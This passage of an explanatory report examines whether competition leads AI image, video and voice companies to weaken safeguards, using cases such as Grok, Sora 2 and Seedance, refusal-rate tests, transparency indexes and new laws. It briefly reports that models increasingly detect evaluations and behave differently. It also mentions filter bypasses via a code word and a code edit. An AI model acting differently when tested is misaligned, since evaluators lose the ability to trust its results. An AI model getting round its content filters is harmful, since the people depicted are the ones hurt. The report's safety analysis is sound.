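On 11 June 2026, the Canadian commissioner found that both companies had broken privacy law, and recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they could prove that its safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused the suspension, but accepted other recommendations, including yearly outside audits. The commissioner cannot fine them or force them to comply (JURIST, *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent*, 2026). In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and the courts have yet to rule on their claims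 (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026).

### OpenAI's Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing its videos. Meta had launched Vibes, a similar feed of AI videos, five days earlier, and Google's Veo 3 had been producing video with sound since May. The Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that goes to short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

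OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* identified misleading videos and the use of people's likeness without consent as new risks. The company promised to start with limited invitations, block all video uploads, restrict uploads of photographs that showed realistic people, and set strict rules for content involving minors. People who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves in the app and chose who could use the recording.

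These rules for living people were much stricter than those xAI applied three months later, when it added a button for editing strangers' photographs. Limiting new users by invitation was a weaker safeguard, since the app still passed a million downloads in under five days.

OpenAI's consent rule for Sora did not cover dead celebrities, and the model could generate copyrighted characters unless their owners asked OpenAI to block them. Users quickly filled the app with videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu, and of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims, and Sora produced videos for 16 of the claims.

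OpenAI changed its rules quickly. On 3 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the owners of characters more control over their use, with a system closer to asking permission first. On 16 October, at the request of King's estate, OpenAI stopped users from depicting him. Four days later it promised stronger protection for actors' voices and faces in a joint statement with Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. The Associated Press attributes the crackdown on depictions of public figures to complaints from families and the union.

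Rivals had moved first, but OpenAI did not cite them as a reason. It presented its approach as learning from how people used the model and adjusting the safeguards in response. Demand could explain the gap in safeguards for characters just as well as competition could, since familiar characters make funny videos that people share. OpenAI may also have wanted a stronger position in talks with studios, which had more reason to negotiate once their characters appeared throughout the app. Disney agreed to license its characters that December.

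Tightening the rules may have contributed to the fall in Sora's downloads that winter, though the novelty may simply have worn off.

### ByteDance's Seedance 2.0

ByteDance faced the same problem when it launched Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, four months after OpenAI's change of course. Users posted clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and well-known actors. Disney accused ByteDance of supplying the model with a "pirated library" of its characters, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent their own demands. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, then sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

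By 16 February, three days after Disney's letter, ByteDance was promising new safeguards against copying characters and celebrities, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). It said it would "strengthen current safeguards", which implies that it already had some, but ChannelNews' *Tiktok Owner Bytedance Faces Hollywood Backlash Over AI Videos* reports that ByteDance would not give details. The MPA replied that it needed far more than general statements. In March, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted that ByteDance had still not explained what it would change.

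There is little reporting on concrete limits. AI Musicpreneur, a site about AI and the music business, says ByteDance disabled image uploads. The Decoder mentions rumours that the copyright complaints were also delaying part of the model's release.

Seedance 2.5 accepts reference images, so any general ban on uploading them did not last. ByteDance may still block some images, such as photographs of celebrities or film stills. Testers could check by giving 2.5 and the earlier version the same photographs and character requests, then comparing refusal rates. A lower rate in 2.5 would be evidence that ByteDance loosened its limits once the complaints died down.

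OpenAI and Google already had video models with sound, so rivals had again moved first. ByteDance has not said that their lead influenced its safeguards, and no former employee has described the decision in the way xAI's staff did. Warner Bros. suggested another explanation, that ByteDance was following a familiar pattern in which AI companies use copyrighted material to publicise a product and add safeguards once lawyers get involved. The Decoder writes that OpenAI had done this more than once.

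If Warner Bros. is right, competition could still have played an indirect part. ByteDance had seen Sora's characters help make the app famous, and had then seen Disney agree to license them. A company could conclude from this that launching without permission is worthwhile, even if it doesn't fear losing customers to its rival. But this is speculation, and ByteDance may simply have given less attention to American copyright owners because it launched the model first in China.

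The studios got a public response within days, while women whose photographs Grok altered waited longer and got a weaker one. Since at least June 2025, users had been posting about requests for Grok to undress people in photographs, and one of these posts got more than 27 million views. An ordinary person would find it difficult to threaten an expensive lawsuit over a single picture, as a large film company can over a character like Darth Vader.

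### Two decisions to hold back

In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It had developed the model in late 2022 but gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also added a watermark. It explained that cloned voices posed serious risks, especially in an election year. In January, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

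OpenAI's rival ElevenLabs had sold voice cloning to the public since 2023. A year after OpenAI announced its own voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, TechCrunch reported that it was still in limited preview. OpenAI has since let approved business customers create custom voices if the speaker records a statement of consent. Microsoft researchers also held back a voice-cloning model, VALL-E 2, saying in 2024 that they had no plans to put it into a product.

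OpenAI's restraint probably cost the company little money, because it could sell the same technology through preset voices in ChatGPT and a service for developers without letting customers clone any voice they chose. The restraint may also have had little effect on fraud, because criminals could use a competitor's product. Still, the case shows that a provider can keep a marketable product restricted for years while a rival sells something similar.

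ByteDance made a comparable decision about faces during the launch of Seedance 2.0, which angered Hollywood. In February 2026 Pan Tianhong, a Chinese video blogger, showed that the model could produce something close to his real voice from a photograph of his face. ByteDance then suspended the use of real people as source material, before Disney sent its letter. AI Musicpreneur links a ban on image uploads to the studios' complaints, but that ban may be the same change, in which case the complaints did not cause it.

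The feature was one of the model's selling points, and Chinese competitors were eager for the same customers. But ByteDance had other reasons to be careful. Chinese rules already required providers of face and voice editing to have users obtain consent, and Stephen Chow's agent had publicly complained. A company that expects trouble soon in its home country may tighten a safeguard to protect itself, whatever its rivals are doing.

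### Comparing the five decisions

| Decision | Had a rival moved first? | Stated or reported reason | What happened to the safeguard | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, edits of real people | Yes, ChatGPT was far ahead | Former staff describe a push to catch up; the company blames abusive users | Weak filter, tightened after about 11 days but still leaky | Ideology, demand, carelessness |
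| Sora 2, characters and dead celebrities | Yes, Meta and Google | OpenAI wanted to learn from use | No block by default, tightened within three weeks | Demand, talks with studios |
| Seedance 2.0, characters | Yes, OpenAI and Google | None given | Weak or missing block, with vague promises to improve it | Publicity, launch in China |
| Seedance 2.0, real faces and voices | Yes, OpenAI and Google | Concerns about misuse | Feature suspended within days | Chinese rules, complaints |
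| Voice Engine | Yes, ElevenLabs | Fraud and elections | No general release | Income from preset voices |

A rival had launched first in all five cases, including the two in which the company held back. Competition therefore does not always weaken safeguards, and a rival's earlier launch is poor evidence that competition caused a weak safeguard. Grok is the only case in which company insiders linked lax safety to the wish to catch up.

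xAI also faced much the same competitors as OpenAI and Google, which kept stricter limits on pictures of real people. It was further behind, which may have made it more willing to take risks. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who fell behind showed some sign of this, but the effect was weak. xAI also differed from the other two companies in its owner, its ideology and the size of its safety team, so its position in the market can't explain the contrast on its own.

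#### What cases like these can establish

If the accounts from xAI's former staff are accurate, pressure to catch up helped weaken the safeguards on at least one widely used image generator. One well-documented case is enough to show that competition can have this effect.

The cases don't show what the company would have done without rivals. A monopolist with Musk's views might have released the same editor. Better evidence would be an internal message in which a manager approves a launch before the filter is finished because a competitor is about to release its own product. Lawsuits such as Virginia's could uncover such messages, since each side can usually demand documents from the other before trial.

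Case reports also cannot establish how common rushed launches are, and the choice of cases can lead to a large overestimate. Suppose companies launch 200 media generators and rush 60 of them because of a rival. If 20 percent of the rushed launches and 5 percent of the other 140 end in scandal, there will be 12 scandals after rushed launches and 7 after the rest. Someone who studied only the scandals would find that 63 percent of them followed rushed launches, although only 30 percent of all launches were rushed.

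Decisions to withhold a model are harder to find than launches. An unreleased model harms no one and gets little press coverage, and the company may never disclose it. Voice Engine is an exception because OpenAI announced it. Companies have reason to publicise decisions that make them look responsible, so the known examples of restraint may be more flattering than is typical.

A fairer study would apply the same four questions to every image, video and voice generator that the leading providers released in a given year. The researchers would have to choose the list before they knew which launches caused trouble. For most launches, they would find release dates and published rules but no inside account of the decision, because employees seldom go to a newspaper or a court about a launch that went well.

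## Comparisons of safety practice, published commitments and expert surveys

Case reports over-represent scandals, so researchers have also compared whole groups of companies. They have sent the same harmful prompts to several generators, checked pictures for watermarks, scored what companies disclose and graded their safety policies.

### The same harmful requests, sent to several generators

*Fake Image Factories*, a March 2024 report by the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested 40 prompts on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The prompts asked for misleading pictures about the American election, such as ballots in a rubbish bin. The generators produced a misleading picture in 41 percent of the 160 tests. Midjourney did so in 65 percent of its tests, compared with an average of about a third for the other three. With only 40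 prompts, chance could move Midjourney's figure by about 15 points either way, but the gap is about twice that, so it is probably real.

ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator refused every request to show a candidate. Requests for scenes of election fraud, which don't have to show a famous person, succeeded more often. OpenAI and Microsoft had more money and more to lose than the two image startups, which may explain their stricter filters. But four companies are too few to establish a pattern. Midjourney began blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump later that month.

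CCDH then tested six voice-cloning tools with recordings of eight politicians, asking each tool for five false statements in each politician's voice. It got a convincing clip in 193 of the 240 tests (80 percent). Speechify and PlayHT blocked none of the requests. ElevenLabs blocked those for British and American politicians but not those for politicians from the European Union. The company had recent experience of the danger, because researchers had traced the fake Biden call of January 2024 to its software. None of the six tools came from a large technology firm, so company size can't explain why their results differed so much.

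ElevenLabs did less well in March 2025, when Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, assessed how six voice-cloning companies protected ordinary people. ElevenLabs and three others asked customers for little more than a ticked box to confirm that they had the right to clone a voice. Descript and Resemble AI made it harder to clone someone's voice without consent. A filter that recognises a president's voice does not stop a fraudster from cloning a private person's voice to deceive their relatives.

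These tests measure what the products did, so they are better evidence than any policy document. But all of them are over a year old, and the companies have since replaced their models. A single round of testing also can't show whether filters weakened as competition grew. Refusal rates can mislead too, because a generator that refused every prompt mentioning a person would get a perfect score but be nearly useless. A fair comparison would also measure how often each generator refuses harmless prompts.

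### Who marks generated pictures

In a study published in 2025, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University checked 50 widely used image generators. Only 19 (38 percent) adequately marked their images in a form that software could read.

Many popular image generators are apps that run another company's model, often an open-weight one such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX. The model's developer may supply watermarking code, but the app's maker can leave it out. A large firm that controls both the model and the app can watermark every picture, as Google does with SynthID. Whether pictures are watermarked therefore depends more on how many companies are between the model and the customer than on how many providers are in the market.

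Companies also mark AI-generated content in different ways. In early 2024, OpenAI began attaching a signed record of origin to its images. The record is stored in the file's metadata, so a screenshot does not preserve it. Google's SynthID changes the pixels and survives more editing. Even a good mark helps only if someone checks for it. When the Washington Post uploaded a marked Sora video to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was not real.

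The Maastricht audit came before the main legal duties to mark AI content took effect, so it gives a rough idea of what companies did voluntarily. In November 2025, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still described the use of marking tools as inconsistent. Without a repeat of the audit on the same 50 generators, nobody can say whether competition has reduced marking or the new laws have increased it.

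### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 about what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and the companies could then contest their scores.

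The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

Midjourney, which shares last place with xAI, is the only company in the index whose assessed model generates images. It scored zero on disclosure of its training data, its computing power, the risks it had considered and its safeguards against them. It was the only one of the 13 companies that published no evaluation of what its model can do. Most of its points came from its terms of use, rules for customers and release notes. Stability AI did not reply to the researchers, and Adobe and Microsoft declined to take part.

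xAI's score is for Grok 3 as a text model, so it says nothing about the image editor that caused the scandal a few weeks after the index appeared.

Part of the fall in the average comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also added companies that had never taken part. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. Meta released Llama 4 without the kind of technical report it had published for Llama 2.

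Competition is one reason companies withhold information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic wrote that it withheld the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Wan and colleagues also point to copyright lawsuits, which give companies a reason to hide their training data whether or not they have rivals.

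#### Large firms and startups

Wan and colleagues report average scores of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for startups. They list xAI among the established firms because it owns X, but leave it out of the 46.4 average. With xAI counted as an established firm, the individual scores give averages of 41.0 for the six established firms and 40.4 for the seven startups, and a median of 35 for both groups. Without IBM, the established firms' average would fall from 41.0 to 30.

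The type of customer makes a much bigger difference. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68 points. Midjourney and Meta, which mainly serve consumers, average 22.5, and companies that do both average 30. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of its risks and can demand to know what went into it, while consumers usually have little use for that information. Most media generators depend heavily on consumers, so their makers have less commercial reason to be open.

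#### What a disclosure score leaves out

A company can earn a point for reporting how well its safeguards work even if the safeguards work badly. None of the 100 indicators measures how often a generator produces an undressed image of someone on request. IBM's 95 points are for a text model, so they don't show how an IBM image model would behave.

A company's score also depends on who prepared its report. Seven companies prepared their own, and their scores averaged about twice those of the six, including Midjourney and xAI, whose reports the researchers compiled from public sources. Some facts, such as a company's internal organisation, are almost impossible to find from outside. On six indicators that depend entirely on public material, the companies that prepared their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The companies that didn't prepare their own reports therefore seem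 more secretive, but the difference seems smaller than the gap in overall scores.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge safety more directly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weigh as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, with an A counting as 4.0 and an F as 0.

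| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies fell, one rose and three stayed where they were. xAI's fall was the most closely connected with media generation. It failed the "current harms" area, where reviewers cited Grok's undressing of people, including minors. It also left the institute's questionnaire unanswered for the first time. The institute had just added an indicator for major safety incidents, so the scandal counted for more than it would have in the previous edition. Google DeepMind, by contrast, got credit for strong watermarking.

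These grades don't separate large firms from startups either. Google, Meta and Alibaba average 1.40, and the other six average 1.21. If xAI counts as a large firm, the order reverses, with large firms averaging 1.21 and the rest 1.32. Anthropic and OpenAI, which began as startups, are at the top, and Mistral, another startup, is at the bottom.

The index is a poor guide to the media market as a whole. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by the strength of their general models, so the index leaves out Midjourney, Runway, ElevenLabs, Black Forest Labs, Kuaishou and ByteDance. Watermarking is one of 37 indicators, while a whole area covers plans for preventing human extinction or permanent loss of control. A company can also gain credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, or for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised.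 The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are truthful.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, finds a similar pattern across the industry. Work on responsible AI is growing, but more slowly than deployment, so it could cover a smaller share of what companies release each year.

### Promises that depend on rivals

More companies now have written safety policies. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one for their most capable models in 2025. Around the same time, several leading companies made their promises conditional. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the safety index as a sign that voluntary measures are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

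A marginal-risk clause in a provider's safety policy allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparable model without those safeguards. "Marginal" means that the provider counts only the risk its own model adds to the risk that already exists. Three leading companies adopted versions of this idea within about six months.

| Provider | Policy | When added | Wording | What the company must do |
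|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | October 2024 | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | February 2025 | adoption "may depend on" what others do | No specific test |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | "may adjust our requirements" | Confirm the rival's release, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in total risk and stay more protective than the rival |

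OpenAI's version is the strictest of the three because it sets conditions that outsiders could at least partly check. Google DeepMind's is the loosest, since it presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it would help no one if Anthropic alone stopped training models. One reviewer quoted by the Future of Life Institute said the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

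The companies name competition in their own documents as a reason they may weaken safeguards, which is much better evidence of motive than the timing of a launch. But the clauses only permit weaker safeguards, and a company may never use them. They also concern catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. OpenAI's filter against sexual deepfakes comes under other rules, so the company could weaken it without invoking the clause.

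The companies argue in their defence that holding back alone may leave the total risk unchanged. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, they say, a refusal by OpenAI protects nobody and sends ordinary customers to a company that cares less about safety. The objection is that if every provider is allowed to follow the least careful one, that provider sets the standard for the whole industry. Reviewers for the index warned of this effect, calling it a race to the bottom.

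#### An image generator with one careless rival

Suppose five image generators each get 1,000 requests a month to undress someone in a photograph. Four have a filter that stops 90 percent of these requests, and the fifth has no filter.

Together, the four filters block 3,600 requests. The defence is correct only if everyone whose request is blocked switches to the unfiltered generator, in which case people still make all 5,000 pictures. Some will give up instead, because they don't know about the other generator, don't want another subscription or asked only on a whim. If a third of those blocked switch, the total is 2,600 pictures: 1,000 from the unfiltered generator's own users, 400 that slip through the filters and 1,200 from people who switch. Removing the four filters would nearly double the total, to 5,000.

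If one careful company copied its careless rival and dropped its filter, it would add 600 pictures a month. Each company that does this on the argument that users can go elsewhere also makes the argument more accurate for the next company. With two unfiltered generators available, perhaps half of the users turned away would find one, and each remaining filter would prevent 450 pictures a month instead of 600.

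Grok provides some evidence on how many people switch. Apps for undressing people in photographs had been on sale for years before xAI added its editing button, yet large numbers of these images appeared on X within days of the button's release. This surge suggests that convenience creates much of the demand, although some of the images would have existed anyway.

The strength of the defence also depends on the type of harm. It is strongest for the hazards these clauses were written for, because once one model has made working instructions for a weapon available, a second copy may add little danger. It is weaker for deepfakes because each one has its own victim, and a woman whose picture was altered with one generator is harmed no less because another could have done it.

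If applied honestly, OpenAI's condition that total risk must not meaningfully rise would forbid the first company in this example from dropping its filter. OpenAI's other condition, that a company stay more protective than its rival, would allow a filter that stopped only 10 percent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who judges whether the conditions are met. At OpenAI, company leaders can override the internal safety group, and the index's reviewers want that to change.

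A careless rival may also improve, as xAI did when it tightened Grok's filter on X. A competitor that had matched Grok's weak filter in the first week would then have had the weakest one on the market.

### What experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025.

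One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which the survey defined as an AI race among companies or states that makes unsafe releases more likely. Each expert assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses).

Experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average if companies and governments took no further measures. That was level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks as the highest of the 24 risks. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 16.6 percent, which fell to about 7 percent with practical, affordable countermeasures. This was one of the largest falls for any of the risks, so the experts seem to think the danger from racing can be reduced.

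Experts rated only the risks they knew well, and 68 of the 272 named competitive dynamics as one of their fields. The study gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6 percent for their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Individual answers must have varied far more than this interval, which describes only the uncertainty about the average. If all 68 answered, its width implies a standard deviation of about 20 points. For example, 51 experts answering 5 percent and 17 answering 51 percent would give much the same average and spread. A typical expert may therefore be considerably less worried than the average suggests.

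When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 percent. People who study AI races may understand them better than other experts do, or they may have chosen the subject because it already worried them.

Saeri and colleagues mention further reasons for caution. Some participants had nominated themselves, and earlier research found that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with good forecasting records. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company, so few panelists had seen a launch decision from inside. The survey also put sexual imagery in a separate category with fraud and scams, so its rating of competitive dynamics concerns a much broader danger than a missing filter on an image generator.

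Bengio and colleagues also see a conflict between speed and safety. They report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Companies would then need more time to test a model properly, but competition gives them a reason to shorten testing.

A belief shared by many experts is weaker evidence than a measurement. The experts read much of the same research and news, so 68 similar answers are not 68 independent observations. They may also be generalising from a few well-known cases, such as Grok. Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 yet, but anyone with subscriptions to the four image generators can repeat CCDH's 40 prompts and count the refusals.

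## Safety rules that bind every provider

If the law requires every company to use a filter, none of them can win customers by dropping it. In the filter game, a large enough fine had this effect, and both companies earned 10.

The outcome is different if the law covers only one company. Suppose company A has to keep its filter, but company B doesn't because it is small or based abroad. B drops its filter and earns 13, while A earns 7. Without any law, both would drop their filters and earn 9 each. The partial rule still halves the harm to outsiders, from 12 to 6, but it leaves A worse off than no rule would. Whether a safety rule removes the pressure to cut safeguards therefore depends on how many of a company's real competitors have to follow it.

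### Marking generated media in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The package came into force six days before the original August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

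The postponement briefly favoured companies that were already selling. A provider that launched a video generator on 1 August had four months to add a watermark, while one that launched on 3 August needed it from the first day. This gave providers with nearly finished models a reason to release them in July.

Breaking the marking duty can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into very large platforms such as X. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

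#### The code of practice

A voluntary code published in June 2026 sets out how to comply. Its drafters concluded that no single marking technique is good enough, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), so companies that sign it usually have to use at least two. For example, a provider might attach signed metadata to an image file and hide a watermark in the pixels.

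Signatories also have to offer a detector, normally free of charge. They have to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026), so that a journalist with a suspicious picture doesn't have to try every company's tool. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, quotes a further commitment to keep existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when a system transforms someone else's file. If a user makes a picture in one generator and animates it in another, the record of its origin should survive.

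On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the providers' section of the code. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, but also the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the media market the code covers. xAI, Midjourney, Runway, ElevenLabs and ByteDance were not on the list. Of the seven companies in Arena's December video table, only Google and Black Forest Labs had signed.

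A company that hasn't signed the code of practice still has to mark its output, and it has to convince the authorities that its own methods are adequate. For signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

Signing doesn't prove that a company changed its product either. Google was already using SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presents the signature as a continuation of earlier work. A generator that had no watermark in July but had one in December would be better evidence, especially if its maker cited the law as the reason.

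#### Open-weight models and foreign providers

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other requirements, but not from marking. The duty falls on whoever offers the finished system. If a startup builds a picture app on an open-weight model, the startup must make sure the pictures carry a mark. When the Maastricht researchers did their audit, app makers could still leave the mark out.

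The duty doesn't help with people who run the model at home. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the code suggested that developers build marks into the weights of open models during training. Users would then have to retrain or damage the model to remove the marks, rather than delete a few lines of code. In April, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models, but the final version softened the rules on model-level marking. The softer rules matter more now that open-weight video models have nearly caught up with closed ones.

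The AI Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. But fines are harder to collect from some providers than from others. ByteDance has offices, advertisers and many millions of users in Europe, so it has a lot to lose. An anonymous website that takes payment in cryptocurrency can ignore EU regulators and reopen under a new name if the authorities block it.

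### China's labelling rules

China's rules on labelling generated content have been in force longer, since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies require one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that names the provider. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

China also requires platforms to check uploaded files for the metadata label and to tell viewers when they find one. If a file has no label but the platform detects signs of AI generation, the platform must mark it as suspected AI content. Most of the Western platforms in the Washington Post's test gave viewers no such warning.

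The rules set no fines of their own and rely on penalties in other Chinese laws. They allow a provider to supply a file without the visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

WeChat, Douyin and Weibo all introduced or expanded tools for declaring AI content around the time the rules took effect. The shared timing makes the law a much more likely cause than competition or customer demand, but it doesn't show how many unlabelled clips still get through.

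The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. ByteDance, Kuaishou and Alibaba therefore face the same requirements when they compete at home, but a version of Seedance or Kling sold only abroad could leave the labels out. Most of their foreign rivals don't offer their generators in China, so they have little reason to complain about the labels.

### Removing intimate images in the United States

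The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to let people request the removal of such images, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The FTC, a consumer protection agency, enforces these platform requirements.

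The Act mainly covers websites and apps where users post content, as the law firm Wiley explains in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. It doesn't require filters on image generators. A company that owns both the generator and the platform, as SpaceXAI does with Grok and X, must handle removal requests for what its model produces, so a better filter leaves it with fewer requests. A company that sells only a generator can leave that work to the platforms its customers use.

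The limit to identical copies also matters more for generated images than for leaked photographs. A leak may involve only one photograph, but someone with an image editor can make fifty different fakes from one portrait in an afternoon, and the victim may have to find and report each one.

In the weeks after the deadline, the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools that they appeared to have no removal process. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so a site that ignored 20 valid requests could owe more than $1 million. The warnings suggest that some companies missed the deadline. In September, the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Neither source shows whether the 12 companies changed their sites or how quickly the big platforms now remove images.

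### Bans on tools that undress people

#### The EU's ban

The EU went further and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban and another on AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

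A provider breaks the law if its system is intended for this purpose, or if people can easily and repeatedly get such images from its general-purpose tool because the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second condition covers products like Grok's image editor, whose maker said it never meant to allow sexual deepfakes. Providers must account for tricks they could have foreseen, unless these involve significant technical changes. A code word such as "floss" in the Grok case would probably count as foreseeable, at least after the first reports.

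Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A company that develops a better filter may therefore raise the standard that its competitors have to meet, whereas a marginal-risk clause has the opposite effect.

The ban covers only realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity. The Parliament and Council explicitly exclude partly nude pictures that do neither. A generator could therefore still put women in bikinis, as Grok did, without breaking this rule, although privacy or other laws might apply.

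The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. For most companies the higher of the two figures is the limit, but for small ones it is the lower. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million or a comparably small balance sheet. They did so for the marking duty but not for the prohibited practices. The results are uneven:

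| Company's yearly turnover | Maximum fine for missing marks | Maximum fine under the undressing ban |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million (small firm) | €0.3 million | €0.7 million |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | €35 million |
| €100 billion (large firm) | €3 billion | €7 billion |

The middle company could lose up to 35 percent of a year's turnover, and the other two up to 7 percent. The authorities have to consider whether a smaller company could survive the penalty.

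Open-weight generators are the hardest case. Users of the early Stable Diffusion models could switch off the safety filter by changing a line of code. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that change is a "significant technical modification". If it isn't, a developer may need to make the model itself worse at producing such images, for example by removing nude pictures from its training data. Under the law, any corrections required after release should take account of how the developer distributed the system. That is sensible, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but an open-weight developer may then have to do less about the same abuse than a competitor that runs its model online.

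#### Britain and Minnesota

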